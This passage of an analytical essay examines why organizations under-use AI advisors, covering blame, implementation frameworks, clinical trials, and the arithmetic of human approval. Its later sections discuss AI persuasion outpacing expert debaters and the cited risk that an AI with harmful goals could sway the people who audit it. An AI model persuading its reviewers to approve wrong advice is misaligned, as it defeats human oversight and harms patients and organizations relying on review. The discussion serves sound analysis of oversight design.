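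Some of this is algorithm aversion, but blame also seems to matter. Participants assigned less blame to technology than to people, and some who had imagined asking the analyst said the analyst was at fault. An AI cannot take the blame in this way, so a company may pay a consultant to repeat what its own software recommended. Patients may reinforce this preference for human advice. Kornowicz and colleagues cite research in which people trusted doctors who used computer-aided diagnosis less than doctors who consulted a colleague.

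The experiment covers only the two cases where things went wrong, and participants imagined making a choice that the researchers had picked for them. It does not measure how much people would regret ignoring an AI that turned out to be right, and that regret could instead make them more likely to follow its advice.

Concern for reputation can have a similar effect before anything goes wrong. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, employees override a better AI to avoid looking unskilled. Suppose a manager believes that good analysts override the AI in a tenth of cases and weak ones never do. A weak analyst can then look good by overriding it in a tenth of cases at random. The manager could remove this temptation by judging analysts only on the accuracy of their final decisions.

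### Managers whose decisions become checkable

Senior executives can also compare a manager's decisions with an AI's recommendations. Before the 15 firms in the hiring study introduced their job test, a manager could blame a poor hire on bad luck. Afterwards, the firm could count how often each manager passed over a higher-rated applicant and how long the chosen workers stayed. Managers with good judgment might welcome such a record. Managers who suspect their judgment is poor, or who owe their position to nobody being able to check it, have a reason to oppose the tool even if they believe it works.

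*Are Humans the Greatest Bottleneck to AI Progress?* (2025), an article from the American think tank AEI, argues that middle managers delay or quietly sabotage AI projects because they see them as a threat to their teams and careers. Wharton Human-AI Research's *The Real Barrier to AI Agent Adoption Isn't Technology — It's Psychology* adds that AI agents can threaten skilled workers' professional identity by taking over tasks that only they could do. Both accounts are plausible, but neither distinguishes self-interest from good judgment. A manager who delays a project may be protecting their career or may know that the software fails on the department's hardest cases.

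A company could test whether fear of being checked discourages managers from using an AI advisor by introducing the same AI in two sets of departments. In one set, senior executives would see how each manager's decisions compared with the AI's recommendations, and in the other only the manager would see the comparison. If managers in the second set used the AI more, that fear was part of the problem. If use was equally low in both, the company should look for faults in the tool.

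### Caution and correlated errors

AEI's article also blames corporate lawyers, whose first question about an AI is what could go wrong. They have good reason to ask, because an AI that every doctor follows can make the same mistake in every clinic, while one doctor's colleagues may not share that doctor's blind spot.

Suppose that doctors working alone misdiagnose 10% of patients, that an AI misdiagnoses 5%, and that each patient sees two doctors. If the doctors disagree, further tests find the right answer. Two doctors who work alone and make independent errors will both be wrong about 1% of patients. If both follow the AI, they will both be wrong about 5%, although each has become more accurate. The best arrangement is for one to follow the AI and the other to work without it, since both will then be wrong about 0.5% of patients if their errors are independent.

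Some reluctance to follow an AI can therefore protect patients, even if the doctor's motive is fear of blame. But a hospital that relies on this fear has no control over which doctors ignore the AI or in which cases. It could get the same protection more reliably by assigning one of each patient's doctors to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Fear of blame could also push both doctors toward the AI, since the mock jurors in Bernstein's study were harshest on the radiologist who missed what the AI had found.

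## What implementation science says about putting advice into practice

*Implementation science* studies how practices known to work come into routine use, and why they often don't. It developed mainly in medicine, where the problem is old. In 1843 Oliver Wendell Holmes told a Boston medical society that doctors should wash their hands before examining pregnant women, and the profession took decades to agree. Blame and split incentives explain some such delays, but good practices also stall where nobody would lose by adopting them.

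### The 17-year figure

Researchers in the field often write that evidence takes 17 years to reach practice. The figure comes from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000), in which Balas and Boren examined nine medical procedures. They divided each procedure's latest rate of use by the number of years since a landmark trial. Mammography, for example, had reached 70.4% of eligible women about 15 years after its trial, a gain of 4.7 percentage points a year. The average gain was 3.2 points a year, and at that pace a new procedure needs 15.6 years to go from zero to 50%. Other studies suggested that findings take at least 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks, which leaves 9.3 years for doctors to act on them. Adding roughly a year for a journal to review and print the original paper gives about 17.

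The procedures behind this average vary widely. On the same data, cholesterol screening would reach 50% use in about eight years, while clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks would take 45. The mean of the nine separate times is about 20 years, longer than the original average, which was calculated by averaging the speeds first and so gives the slow procedures less influence. The method also assumes that use grows at a constant rate, and it counts from one early trial, although a careful doctor might wait for a second.

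Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on delays in putting medical research into practice and found that few measured the same thing. Some measured from ethical approval and others from the synthesis of a drug, and only Balas and Boren's, which gave an estimate of 17 years, measured through to use in practice. Two other studies also arrived at 17 years, but for different parts of the process. Balas and Boren had added up figures from separate studies of each stage. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and they used 6. Using the whole range would make their estimate 17 to 23 years.

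Morris and colleagues also object to treating every delay as waste, since some of the time is spent checking that a treatment is safe. Doctors widely used the drug lidocaine for 25 years to prevent complications of heart attacks, without evidence that it worked. But delay also reduces the value of research. An earlier study estimated that the health gains from British heart research gave a return of 13% a year if the lag was 10 years, and 6% if it was 25.

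The criticism has had little effect on how people use the number. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, found that 77 of 135 recent papers citing Balas and Boren cited it for the 17-year figure. *So what?* (2025) reports a newer estimate of 13 to 21 years for five cancer control practices, with an average of 15. Delays of more than a decade have been common in medicine, but they vary too much for the average to serve as a forecast for an AI advisor.

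### Two frameworks and one imagined advisor

Implementation researchers use *frameworks*, structured lists of the conditions that help or hinder a new practice. Suppose a hospital buys an AI advisor that recommends when frail older patients can go home and what help they will need there, and that its recommendations are better than the ward team's.

The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) dates from 2009. *The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) User Guide* (2025) counts 48 conditions, some of them subdivided, in five domains:

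- **The innovation.** Is the evidence for the advisor strong, and can the hospital try it on one ward and then undo the change?
- **The outer setting.** Do insurers pay for care at home, and does the law allow earlier discharge on a machine's advice?
- **The inner setting.** Does the advice arrive before the morning round, when the team decides who leaves, and does the ward have staff to arrange the discharges?
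- **The individuals.** Do the people with authority over discharge want the advisor and know how to use it?
- **The process.** Has anyone planned the introduction, involved the nurses and arranged to fix what goes wrong?

A hospital can use the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) to predict particular barriers to acting on advice. For example, if the local home-care agency has no spare staff, patients will stay in hospital even when the ward accepts advice to discharge them. The hospital can then choose a remedy that fits, such as paying for more home care, rather than spend money training doctors who already agree.

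The other framework concentrates on technology. Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Adoption*, call it NASSS, for nonadoption, abandonment, and challenges to scale-up, spread and sustainability. Its users rate a project in seven domains. A domain is *simple* if it has few parts and behaves predictably, *complicated* if it has many interacting parts, and *complex* if it is unpredictable and hard to break into parts. The discharge advisor might look like this:

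| Domain | The discharge advisor | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Patients have several illnesses and recover unpredictably | Complex |
| Technology | Hospital and home-care records are only partly connected | Complicated |
| Value | Beds become free sooner, but the effect on readmissions is uncertain | Complicated |
| Adopters | Relatives have to coordinate the care at home | Complex |
| Organization | The hospital and the home-care agency have separate budgets and conflicting aims | Complex |
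| Wider context | Regulators are still negotiating who is liable | Complicated |
| Adaptation over time | The developer can easily adjust the advisor to local needs | Simple |

Greenhalgh and colleagues found that complicated projects were difficult but possible, while those complex in several domains "rarely, if ever, became mainstreamed". Under NASSS, the discharge advisor therefore has poor prospects. Making the advisor more accurate would improve the value row, but the difficulties with the relatives and the two budgets would remain.

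One of their cases shows how much adoption can depend on things other than the software. Two products in Britain helped families organize care for a relative. A small company designed one without expecting users to need training or support, and fewer than five families ever actively used it. A caregivers' charity developed the other with users, invited families to try it and ran a helpdesk, and more than 1,000 families were using it by the time of the study.

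### Whether the frameworks predict failure

Neither framework has a proven record of predicting failure. Greenhalgh and colleagues built NASSS partly from the six programs it explains, so its fit with them is weak evidence that it can predict failure. They also tried it on ten other programs, but only to check whether it seemed sensible to the people involved ("face validity"), and they doubt that firm predictions are possible.

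Shin, Hamovitch and colleagues (2025), in *The NASSS (Non-Adoption, Abandonment, Scale-Up, Spread and Sustainability) framework use over time*, found 57 studies that had applied the framework. Of these, 33 looked back at a finished implementation, 15 used the framework beforehand and eight used it during the work. Those who used it beforehand mostly wanted to improve a design, which is a good reason to use it but does not test its forecasts. Almost all the studies reported barriers in several domains. If that is true of nearly every project, counting the domains with problems will not separate the failures from the successes.

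CFIR has a similar record. Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2022), in *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback*, cite an earlier review of 26 studies that made substantial use of CFIR, 15 of which applied it after implementation. In their own survey of researchers who had used CFIR, 58% thought it at least partly more complicated than necessary, and only 16% thought people outside research would find it easy. CFIR also gives every condition equal weight, as *Using the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research to Identify Barriers and Facilitators* (2015) points out, so users cannot tell from it whether three small barriers matter more than one large one. Mettert, Dorsey and colleagues (2018), in *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference of the Society for Implementation Research Collaboration*, noted that few of the field's measures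 had been shown to predict anything.

A proper test would have people rate, say, 100 hospital projects before they start, seal the ratings, and compare them with the results two years later. The ratings would have to be more accurate than predicting the same outcome for every project. If 80 of the 100 projects fail, predicting failure every time would be right in 80% of cases but wouldn't help a hospital decide which projects to fund. Until someone runs such a test, the frameworks are best treated as checklists of things to look into.

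### The surgical checklist

The field's hardest case is a 19-item checklist for surgical teams. Before the anesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, the team stops to confirm aloud items such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the sponge count. The checklist costs almost nothing and requires no new skills.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied the introduction of a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. Ontario then had its hospitals adopt surgical checklists and report publicly how often they used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations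 at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after adoption. The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications hardly changed.

One explanation is that Ontario's teams ticked the boxes without carrying out the steps on the checklist. The hospitals reported nearly universal use, but a nurse can complete the form while the surgeon is still outside scrubbing. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape made this argument in an editorial accompanying the Ontario study. On this view, the checklist works by changing how team members talk to one another, and a government order cannot bring about that change within three months.

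The checklist may also never have had such a large effect. The study of eight hospitals had no control group, so other improvements at the time could have contributed to the fall in deaths, as could the teams' knowledge that researchers were watching them. Even with the checklist, teams carried out all six safety steps the researchers tracked in only 57% of operations, compared with 34% before. That change alone seems unlikely to have nearly halved deaths.

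Ontario may also have had less to gain. Its death rate was already half that of the eight hospitals, partly because the operations were different, and many of its teams probably took these precautions anyway. The Ontario result also does not rule out a useful benefit. Its confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which excludes a reduction as large as the original one but is compatible with a 10% reduction.

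Later studies give some support to the view that how hospitals introduce the checklist matters. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced it in random order across surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Haynes and colleagues (2017) studied 14 South Carolina hospitals that completed a long voluntary program of training and coaching. Deaths after surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% at these hospitals and rose slightly at the state's other hospitals. Hospitals that finish a voluntary program may be better run in other ways, so the Norwegian result is stronger evidence. Most likely, the checklist has a real effect, though smaller than the first study suggested, and a mandate can lead hospitals to complete the paperwork without getting most of the benefit.

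A hospital that requires doctors to acknowledge each of an AI's recommendations could likewise get near-perfect compliance on paper without changing many decisions.

### Consultants in Indian textile firms

The checklist studies cannot separate the value of good advice from the value of help in carrying it out, but an experiment with weaving firms near Mumbai comes closer. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants. The consultants recommended 38 ordinary practices, such as recording quality defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and keeping track of stock. Both treatment and control plants got a month of diagnosis, but only the treatment plants then got four months of help putting the recommendations into practice.

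The treatment plants increased their use of the 38 practices by 38 percentage points, and the control plants by 12. Diagnosis with little further help therefore produced about a third of the change. Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17% in the first year, and the researchers estimated that the changes added more than $300,000 a year to a plant's profits. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 at market rates, so it would have paid for itself within a year.

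The owners had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they had not heard of them or did not believe they would help. Many thought their quality was already good enough, and without defect records they could not find out otherwise. Competition did not force them to change either, since badly managed firms could survive.

In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned to the plants about nine years after the experiment began. The treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still clearly ahead of the control plants in both management and performance. Many practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firms, but few had spread to other firms. Plants often dropped a practice because a manager had left or the directors had no time for it. The experiment covered only 17 firms, most of them family businesses,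 so the exact figures may not apply to a hospital. Even so, the gap between the two groups is one of the best available measures of what people do with sound advice when nobody helps them act on it.

### Reminders, feedback and respected colleagues

Health systems usually try cheaper methods than four months of consultants. *Audit and feedback* means measuring what clinicians do and showing them the results, often next to their colleagues', as Penda Health did with its alerts. *Local opinion leaders* are respected clinicians who encourage their colleagues to change. *Reminders* prompt clinicians during or just before a visit.

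Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has reviewed trials of audit and feedback (Ivers et al., 2025), opinion leaders (Flodgren et al., 2019), and reminders (Shojania et al., 2009; Arditi et al., 2017). The table gives each review's median gain in the share of patients who received the recommended care, and the range that contains the middle half of the results.

| Strategy | Median gain (percentage points) | Middle half of results |
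|---|---|---|
| Audit and feedback | 2.7 | 0 to 8.6 |
| Local opinion leaders | 10.8 | 3.5 to 14.6 |
| Reminders on screen | 4.2 | 0.8 to 18.8 |
| Computer-generated reminders on paper | 6.8 | 3.8 to 17.5 |

If half of a hospital's patients now receive the recommended care, typical feedback would raise that to about 53% and an opinion leader to about 61%. The ranking is uncertain because the trials dealt with different behaviors in different places, and because the average gain from feedback was 6.2 points when Ivers and colleagues weighted the trials by size. The gain also depends on the task. Balas and Boren cite an analysis of 33 studies in which prompting doctors about preventive care raised its use by 13.1 points. The gain ranged from 5.8 points for cervical smears to 18.3 for flu vaccination, which takes a minute and needs no change of diagnosis.

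These gains are similar to the 5.8-point gain that Kwan and colleagues found for computerized decision support. No single strategy comes near to closing the gap, and the wide ranges suggest that how a hospital carries out a strategy matters about as much as which one it chooses.

### How many medical AI tools are in routine use

Nobody has a good count of the validated medical AI tools in routine use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,200, according to *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), an account of the *State of Clinical AI* report by researchers at Stanford and Harvard. Clearance allows a company to sell a tool but doesn't show whether hospitals use it. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that less than 2% of AI models have got beyond the prototype stage. Most prototypes are research projects that no hospital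 could have bought, so we can infer little from this estimate about how hospitals treat finished tools.

Hospitals can adopt a technology but rarely use it, so counting adopters can be misleading. Greenhalgh and colleagues cite an audit in Norway, where 75% of hospitals had adopted remote consultations in principle, but these made up fewer than 1% of outpatient visits in participating specialties in 2013.

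Many tools go unused because nobody has shown that they help. The *State of Clinical AI* report describes a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI. Nearly half of the studies used exam-style questions, and only 5% used data from real patients. It is sensible for a hospital to decline to buy a tool on such evidence. Handler adds that how a hospital introduces an AI matters as much as its technical performance.

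Even a tool with good evidence takes a lot of work to put into practice. Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care*, followed the first large-scale purchase of a commercial AI system by a Norwegian health trust. The tool, BoneView, detects fractures in X-rays, which are among the simplest conditions in medicine, and it was already on the market with European safety certification. Procurement began in 2020, but the tool was not running at all five sites until the end of 2023.

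Much of that time went on choosing a supplier and checking the tool against 1,600 local images at the first hospital and about 300 at each of the others. Radiologists' confidence in the tool depended on these checks. The hospital trust involved the radiologists early but brought in the radiographers, who take the images, only later, although the radiographers' work changed more. The results took one to five minutes to arrive, which slowed the radiographers down. Patients waited less and made fewer emergency visits, but the radiologists' workload fell little at first. Severinsen and colleagues conclude that changing the organization was harder than connecting the software.

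Telling doctors more about a tool may not achieve much. Kim and colleagues asked 420 American physicians to imagine using an AI advisor and randomly varied whether they read five sentences about it or ten. The longer version added where the developers had trained the AI, what data they had used and how accurate it was. The added detail had no clear effect on the physicians' confidence or on how useful they thought the AI was. However, the cases were imagined, and reading five extra sentences is much less persuasive than seeing a tool succeed on one's own patients.

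Reports of success also need careful reading. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026), in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, describe high adoption of an advisor for newborn care in rural Kenya. Staff used it for more than 500 babies in ten months, with help from colleagues trained as coaches, and 92% of those surveyed found it useful. But about 85% of the cases came from one hospital, and the study does not report what share of all newborns the cases represented or measure whether staff followed the advice.

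### What a more capable advisor could do itself

Some of these barriers are problems of information, and a better AI could remove much of them. It can read a trial the day it is published, without waiting for the findings to reach a textbook. By Balas and Boren's rough arithmetic, eliminating that stage would cut the delay from 15.6 years to 9.3. But part of the delay is spent waiting for findings to be confirmed, and the AI would have to wait for that too.

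A capable advisor could also adapt to the place where it is used. Morton, Santillo and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care*, interviewed 23 British clinicians about software that gives advice on asthma. The clinicians doubted recommendations when they could not see the reasons for them. One doctor wanted the software to use the patient's current dose and the local list of approved drugs to name the exact prescription. A language model with access to the records could do this now. It could also write the training materials, plan the rollout ward by ward and give every doctor individual feedback each week at almost no cost. The Cochrane results suggest that ordinary feedback produces a gain of a few percentage points, but it is unknown whether an AI's feedback would do better.

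The Indian experiment suggests that AI could play a larger role. Help with carrying out the recommendations roughly tripled the number of practices that plants adopted, and an AI could provide some of that help by drawing up the maintenance schedule, asking each week whether anyone had followed it and analyzing the defects. It would also remain available after a manager left, when practices often lapsed. But the consultants worked in person on the factory floor, and the owners had agreed to make time for them. A researcher could test how much of the effect depends on people by comparing firms that receive only recommendations, firms that also receive an AI's help and firms that also receive help from human consultants.

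Other barriers depend on authority and resources that an advisor does not have. The discharge advisor can draft an agreement between the hospital and the home-care agency, but the two directors have to sign it and one of them has to pay. It cannot hire carers, provide a relative who is willing to help, or change the law on liability. It can recommend a new division of work between nurses and doctors, but the staff still have to change how they work. Some of the clinicians Morton and colleagues interviewed also wanted to keep control of the decision, and a more capable advisor may strengthen that wish.

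Checking that the advisor works takes time as well. Suppose that 20% of frail patients now return to hospital within a month, and that the advisor would reduce this to 17%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 5,200 patients, which takes a year at a hospital that discharges 100 of them a week. A better advisor would shorten the trial only if it reduced readmissions further. If it reduced them to 14%, about 1,200 patients would be enough. The hospital could enroll them in 12 weeks, and would then need another month to see who came back.

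## Human approval as a safeguard and as a delay

A trial of an AI advisor takes months, but a hospital can also have a doctor check each recommendation before anyone acts on it. The doctor can stop wrong advice but will sometimes reject correct advice too, and the patient then loses the benefit. Whether requiring approval does more good than harm depends on how well the people giving it can tell correct advice from wrong.

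### Two acceptance rates

A reviewer here is a person who must approve a recommendation before it takes effect. Suppose the reviewer accepts a share *a* of correct recommendations and a share *w* of wrong ones.

Suppose that 950 of an AI's 1,000 recommendations are correct. A weak reviewer who accepts 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones blocks 380 correct recommendations and 30 errors. This is better than acting on every recommendation only if an error does more than about 12.7 times as much harm as a correct recommendation does good. A strong reviewer who accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones blocks 95 correct recommendations and 45 errors, which lowers the threshold to about 2.1 times.

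In general, let *p* be the share of recommendations that are correct, and let *R* be the cost of acting on a wrong one divided by the benefit of acting on a correct one. Review is better than acting on everything if

*R* > [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *w*)]

If errors are costly enough, though, the organization would do better to ignore the AI altogether. Review is better than ignoring it if

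*R* < [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [*a* ÷ *w*]

The table shows the values of *R* for which review is better than both alternatives.

| Correct recommendations per 1,000 | Weak reviewer (60% and 40%) | Strong reviewer (90% and 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | 12.7 to 28.5 | 2.1 to 171 |
| 990 | 66 to 149 | 11 to 891 |
| 999 | 666 to 1,499 | 111 to 8,991 |

If *a* and *w* are equal, both limits on *R* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so no value of *R* makes review the best choice. For example, a reviewer who accepts half of the correct advice and half of the wrong advice halves the use of the AI without making the accepted advice more reliable. Approval protects people only to the extent that reviewers accept correct advice more often than wrong advice.

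Weak review is also harder to justify when the advice is better. When 990 recommendations are correct, the weak reviewer loses the benefits of 396 of them and stops only six errors, so the review is worthwhile only if an error does more than 66 times as much harm as a correct recommendation does good.

Rare catastrophic errors can still justify a weak reviewer. Suppose nine of the ten errors each cancel out one benefit, and the tenth cancels out 1,000. Acting on every recommendation brings 990 benefits and losses of 1,009, which is slightly worse than having no AI. With the weak reviewer, the organization keeps 594 benefits and can expect losses of about 404, for a net gain of about 190. This assumes the reviewer is as likely to stop the catastrophic error as any other, though an obviously dangerous recommendation would be easier to stop and a subtle one harder.

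Review also takes time. If each review takes time worth a twentieth of a benefit, 1,000 reviews take time worth 50 benefits, and the strong reviewer's threshold at 950 correct recommendations rises from 2.1 to 3.2. The threshold rises further when advice loses value by the hour, as a sepsis warning does.

### What the rates are in practice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong.

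The figures that make these people look like cautious reviewers cover only disagreements. In about 10 of every 100 cases, the person and the AI made the same error, which a reviewer would have approved without hesitation. Across all cases, people accepted roughly 82% of the AI's correct judgments and 55% of its wrong ones. They rejected about 14 right answers and 10 wrong ones per 100 cases, so on average they would have done better by always following the AI.

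Berger and colleagues propose having a person decide without seeing the AI's answer. If the person and the AI disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than showing people the AI's advice, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

But a tie-breaker is a worse safeguard against wrong advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Going by these figures, a tie-breaker is the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer does less than about 1.8 times as much harm as missing a right one.

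### Reliance and automation bias

Automation bias means giving an AI's information too much weight. It differs from mere reliance, which is often sensible. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, but anyone who sensibly follows a good AI will sometimes do that. An experiment demonstrates bias only if it shows that people followed the AI despite having good enough evidence against it.

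Automation bias makes people accept more of both correct and incorrect advice, and automation neglect makes them accept less of both. Correcting either changes how much advice people accept, but does not by itself make them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from 2025 of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers gave them six written cases, with optional diagnostic advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted the AI.

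Physicians who received the flawed advice chose the right leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those who received correct advice. Only half of the first group's cases contained planted errors, so the drop in those cases was probably about twice the average. But part of the gap is help that the first group did not get. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it did not measure how far the errors lowered physicians' accuracy below their unaided level.

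In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did record physicians' answers before they saw the AI's. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when only the AI was right, and kept their own 64.6% of the time when only they were right. In these disagreements they were close to the weak reviewer in the example, and the AI helped mainly because it was right much more often than wrong.

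The physicians also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. Their acceptance depended heavily on that judgment:

| | Accepted correct advice | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No source seemed to support it | 34% | 8% |
| At least one source seemed to support it | 77% | 65% |

It was reasonable on average to trust an answer with a supporting source, because the AI was right about 93% of the time when most raters thought a source supported its answer and 66% when they did not. But the physicians could rarely resist a wrong answer when a source appeared to support it. The second column is based on only 48 decisions, and physicians the AI had already convinced may have been more likely to think its sources supported the answer.

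In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a preregistered experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that assessed both photographs and technical specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. Showing people that the assessments agreed made them follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, while showing them a disagreement had no effect. The participants could not have known that agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right, and in many real systems it would. Still, an organization that shows reviewers more of an AI's workings may get more approval without better judgment.

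Human approval is also a weaker safeguard when people are short of time or when rejecting advice takes extra effort. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied 560 assessments in which pathology experts used AI advice to estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue. The experts changed their judgment to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of these changes turned a right judgment into a wrong one. Time pressure did not make such errors more common, but it made them larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Hospital software creates the same problem if it lets doctors approve advice with one click but requires a written reason for every rejection. The hospital could require a reason in both cases.

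### Loss of skill

A reviewer who judges well today may get worse through lack of practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of this in medicine, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They followed 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI's introduction with 648 that the doctors performed without the AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

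Nobody assigned patients at random, so the patients or the season may account for some of the difference. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with a similar AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimeters in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using the AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Less experienced doctors found more growths while using the AI, but their adjusted detection rate was no higher or lower afterwards than before.

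A modest loss of skill would fit both results, so they conflict less than they seem to. In the Polish study, the estimated reduction in the odds of detection ranges from 11% to 47%. In the Norwegian study, the estimate for experienced doctors ranges from a 24% reduction to a 12% increase. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may not have depended on it enough to lose any skill. The two studies counted different kinds of growth, and three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer after the AI was removed.

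Even a modest loss of skill would matter for approval. If the strong reviewer goes from accepting 90% of correct recommendations and 10% of wrong ones to accepting 75% and 25%, the threshold at 950 correct recommendations triples, from 2.1 to 6.3. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people regularly between versions of a task with and without AI, which would also let a hospital measure how well they perform without it.

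### Judging advice beyond one's own expertise

Reviewers can check some kinds of advice that they could not have produced themselves. For example, a pharmacist who could not have planned a cancer treatment can check whether a dose is safe for the patient's kidneys. Reviewers have no quick test for other advice, such as which research project to pursue.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied judgments of this second kind in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers in the field to score them. When the researchers worked alone, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussing them with a partner. It reached 77% on a final set of 92 pairs of proposals, which Baig and colleagues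 selected for strong confidence and a large difference in scores. The best AI model tested agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs.

Agreement is not accuracy, and nobody knows which proposals would have worked. But suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers are equally accurate and make independent errors. If each is right with probability *q*, they agree with probability

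*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

For this to equal 53%, *q* has to be about 62%, so a researcher would choose the better proposal about as often as the weak reviewer does. If researchers share the same blind spots, their true accuracy is lower. Two reviewers as good as the strong one in the example would agree 82% of the time.

More time might help. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread the text, which a careful second reading would fix. Others were about whether a technique would work, and resolving those requires an experiment.

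The researchers were judging proposals in their own field. Reviewers would presumably do worse when the advisor knows much more than they do. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), cited in one of Anthropic's research posts, argue that automating research is dangerous where flawed human judgment lets an AI's errors pass unnoticed. In such cases, approval adds delay but stops few errors.

### Approval won by persuasion

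An AI can also win approval by arguing well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, either an AI or a human tried to change people's minds about a British policy in a text conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

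The policies were matters of opinion, so the AI did not need a correct answer to succeed. High adherence therefore does not prove that an organization's reviewers judge well. Suppose that an AI's arguments move the weak reviewer from accepting 60% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice to accepting 95% and 93%. With 950 correct recommendations and 50 wrong ones, adherence rises from 59% to 95%, but the reviewer now stops only 3.5 of the 50 errors. The harm from an error would have to be 13.6 times the benefit of a correct recommendation to justify this review, slightly more than before.

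The participants were members of the public discussing politics, and professional reviewers with their own evidence may be harder to persuade. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Hackenburg and colleagues still mention the risk that an AI with harmful goals could sway the people who audit it.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. As a possible defense, an organization could limit how much an AI may write in support of its recommendation, although this would also shorten explanations that reviewers need.

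### Will competition remove approval?

Even where approval is worthwhile, organizations may not keep it. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. As advice improves, reviewing an ordinary recommendation comes to cost more than it saves.
2. An organization that stops reviewing saves money at once, while the errors that review would have stopped are rare, slow to appear or harmful mainly to others.
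3. Customers and investors reward the saving before the errors come to light, so organizations that keep approval lose ground.
4. No law, insurer or agreement makes every competitor keep it.
5. Organizations therefore drop approval even where the full cost of errors would justify it.

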